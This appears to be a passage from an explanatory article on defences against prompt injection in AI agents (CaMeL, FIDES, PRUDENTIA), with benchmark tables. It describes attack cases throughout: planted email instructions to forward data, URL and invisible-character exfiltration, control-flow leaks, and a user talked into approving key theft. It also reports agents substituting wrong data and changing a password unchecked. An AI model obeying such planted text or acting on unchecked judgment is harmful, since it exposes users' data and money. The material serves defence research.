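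5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and its labels, then allows or denies it.

When Dana asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the planner might write this program:

```
mail = search_mail(since="midnight")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mail)
show(summary)
```

The program's second line passes the stranger's email to the quarantined model. That model may well try to follow the email's instruction to find and forward messages about the bid, but it can only return text. No line of the program searches for the bid or sends mail, and the planner never sees the email, so it can't add one in response. The attack on Dana's files therefore fails before any policy has to block it.

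The labels matter when the task itself involves sending something. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send the bid figures to the address in the client's latest email. The program now contains a legitimate call to send mail. A stranger posing as the client could supply a different address, and the steps of the program would be exactly the same. To catch this, the interpreter compares the recipient with the people allowed to read the figures:

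allow the call only if recipients ⊆ readers(data).

If the company's file is open only to Dana, Dana's manager and the real client, the stranger's address fails the test. Combining information narrows the list, because

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If the assistant adds a note that only Dana and the manager may read, the combined message can no longer go to the client either. This protection depends on correct labels and a suitable policy. A fixed plan alone would not have blocked the stranger's address.

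According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with no successful injection of the kind it aims to stop, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

### CaMeL with several agents

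Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on newer models and found that protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a team of agents. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's program puts the summary into its request to a messaging agent. Each agent follows its own rules, but the messaging agent treats the whole request, including the untrusted summary, as its user's instructions, so its planner reads the planted text and adds the email.

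Their fix gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, which the receiving planner can't see. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Each rate comes from 949 attacks with all policies turned off, so it measures only the effect of fixed plans.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL with a separate data channel |
|---|---|---|---|
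| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL clearly helped the two models that were easy to attack. The test can't show much about its effect on GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Chen and colleagues' revised injections often worked on GPT-5.5, so AgentDojo's fixed attacks are now too weak to test the best models.

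The loss in performance was larger on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, where putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in the program.

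### Limits of the guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add new actions to the plan. It assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't help if Dana pastes in an article with a planted instruction. It also assumes that the tools and labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, data with a missing label counts as trusted by default, so one forgotten label could let an attack through.

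Data can also leak through the path a program takes. Garby and colleagues describe a program that first records that a customer is rich, then changes the record if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never marks the record as depending on the balance. The program can then email the record to an outsider. This reveals only one yes-or-no fact, but CaMeL retries failed programs, and repeated runs can reveal more. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find a balance of up to a million euros to the nearest euro. An attacker can't write the program directly, which makes the leak harder to exploit.

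Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and gave a computer-checked proof that its data tracking is sound. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies. The proof covers how the software tracks data, but someone still has to choose the right policy.

CaMeL may also discover a forbidden step only after hours of work, a weakness that Nikolaou and colleagues address with CaMeLoT, which checks every path through a program before the program runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT finds any path that lacks the approval and sends it back to the planner for repair. The way CaMeLoT simplifies loops can make it reject some safe programs.

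Fixed plans are hardest to use when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for windows and pop-ups that it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that plans for such tasks had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo. The paper's system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also shows that an attacker can steer an agent along a branch already in the plan. For example, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click through to a malicious site.

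### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives up the fixed plan to gain flexibility. Its planner works one step at a time and sees trusted results directly, while the software hides untrusted ones behind names like VAR1. The planner can open a hidden result if necessary, but its whole context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks actions with serious consequences.

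The planner often doesn't need to read a whole email. If Dana asks the assistant to add any meeting request from the morning's mail to the calendar, the planner first needs to find out only whether there is one. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer that question, with its output restricted to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. An attacker could still cause a false yes and an invented meeting, but couldn't get the assistant to forward Dana's mail. The policy has to make an exception for such short answers, and Garby and colleagues warn that an auditor can't easily tell a harmless exception from a real leak.

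The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES when the researchers turned off its policies. With policies on, no attack succeeded against either design. The policies therefore provide the security guarantee, while hiding untrusted text mainly keeps the agent useful. FIDES completed an average of eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with policies, and the lead grew to 16 points with o1, a model that reasons before it acts.

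The perfect security result comes partly from how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know in advance where an attacker will put an instruction, so it has to label much more data as untrusted or risk missing some. Many of the lost banking tasks also failed by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. No policy can allow this in general and also guarantee that the agent never follows instructions from a file.

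Some of these ideas have reached products, including the component that chooses permitted sites for Chrome's agent.

### Limiting what leaves and what lasts

Companies can add simpler controls around an assistant they already use. Mail programs and chat windows should not load images from addresses that a model wrote. Willison, discussing Google's guidance on agent security, highlights the question of how a product checks the links and embedded content in an agent's output. EchoLeak showed that the software displaying the answer has to make this check.

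Blocking unknown destinations also helps, but the attacks on Copilot and Superhuman showed that an approved domain can pass data on to someone else. Meta suggests a stricter rule for a travel assistant, which may open only addresses returned by trusted sources and never ones it has put together itself. An address the agent writes can contain a whole stolen sentence. An agent that chooses among n fixed addresses reveals at most

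log₂ n

bits with each choice. With 1,024 addresses, that is 10 bits. Two choices would be enough to give away a six-digit login code, if the attacker could see which addresses the agent opened, so even this rule works best with a short list and a limit on requests.

A separate account with restricted access limits the damage a deceived assistant can do. In Meta's example, a web research agent runs in an isolated browser that isn't logged in to anything. Dana's company could give the mail assistant its own account with access to only one project folder, and give a purchasing agent a card with a €500 limit. If someone deceives the purchasing agent, the company can lose at most €500 through the card.

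Developers can make some actions reversible. A mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. This works well against deletion and unwanted changes if the agent can't purge the deleted files or shorten the delay. It does little against theft, because nobody can take back data that an attacker has already copied.

A useful log records each tool call along with the full context window at that moment, so that an administrator could trace a forwarded message back to the stranger's email and search other mailboxes for the same text. The log will contain private mail, so it needs strict access limits. The agent must also not be able to edit it.

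### Human approval

Nearly all of these designs rely on a person to decide when a policy can't. This is sensible for rare and important actions, but people who see too many requests may stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about tired reviewers, and Meta warns about users who confirm a warning blindly, but neither measures the problem. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite earlier research on this fatigue, but assumed in their own experiments that a person would stop every attack. The Antigravity case, where the agent persuaded its user to approve the theft of private keys, shows that this assumption can fail.

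Dana has good reason to approve quickly. At 20 requests a day for 250 working days, Dana would see 5,000 a year. If one is an attack, approving without reading is the right choice for the other 4,999. Reading each request for ten seconds would take about 14 hours a year, nearly all of it spent on harmless actions.

Better labels can reduce requests for approval. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA tells the planner which policies apply, so that it can avoid steps that need approval. They counted the approvals each design needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed with OpenAI's o3-mini.

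| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If a colleague's email lists ten things to do, Dana can approve the email once. This saves time but makes that one decision much more important. If the email also contains hidden instructions, Dana's approval makes them trusted too, unless the approval screen shows everything the model will read.

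Even a careful reader can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could make an assistant encode secrets in a reply using invisible characters. They also note that checking a draft is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop. Software can remove the invisible characters and show where each part of a request came from, but Dana still has to decide whether a plausible supplier should be paid.

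### Safe actions and true statements

None of these controls ensures that a summary is true. In the CaMeL example, the stranger's email couldn't get anything sent, but it could still change the text that the quarantined model returned. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the summary come back empty. CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded attacks that only change text, according to Narisetty and colleagues, and Meta lists misinformation among the less serious outcomes that its rule doesn't prevent. A false invoice amount can still cost a company money if an employee reads it in the summary and makes the payment, because the policy restricts only the assistant's actions.

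The same designs don't prevent the model's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can't guarantee safety against hallucinations, so it can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. Dana's assistant could run under a perfect policy and still report a Thursday meeting that nobody arranged. Search and abstention reduce such errors, but neither is part of the policy.

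Strict separation can add a new source of error. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' maintenance tasks, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period sometimes returned data for a similar one. The coordinating agent was following a plan fixed in advance, so it continued as if the data were correct. In the FIDES tests, a user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no policy blocked the change.

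Provenance links make false statements easier to find by connecting each sentence in a summary to the passage it came from, so Dana can compare the two. Software should create the links, since a planted instruction can stop the model from citing a source, as in EchoLeak. CaMeL's labels are a good start but too broad by themselves. If one model summarises four emails together, the whole summary carries the labels of all four, which don't show which email each sentence came from.

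The map-reduce pattern can fix this. A separate quarantined model summarises each email, and ordinary software lists the summaries with a link beside each one. The stranger's email can then falsify only its own entry, not the entries about the client or the manager. The list is less useful to Dana, though, because no model can point out that two emails contradict each other.

A link helps only if someone follows it, so software should check the details that matter most. It could check that every date, amount and account number in a summary appears in the visible text of the linked email. This would have caught Gibney's planted €46,200, which appeared only in hidden text, and probably the invented meeting on Thursday at three. It wouldn't catch a correct date attached to the wrong event, or a summary that leaves out a deadline. A second model could look for such errors, as long as it reads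 only the text Dana can see.

Even an accurate summary of a false email is misleading. If a criminal writes new bank details openly in an invoice, the summary's link leads to the right message and every number matches the email. Dana needs to check the details against a source that the sender doesn't control, such as the account number from earlier payments or a call to the supplier on a number already on file. A company can require this check whenever a supplier's bank details change, whether Dana learned of the change from an assistant or read the email in full.
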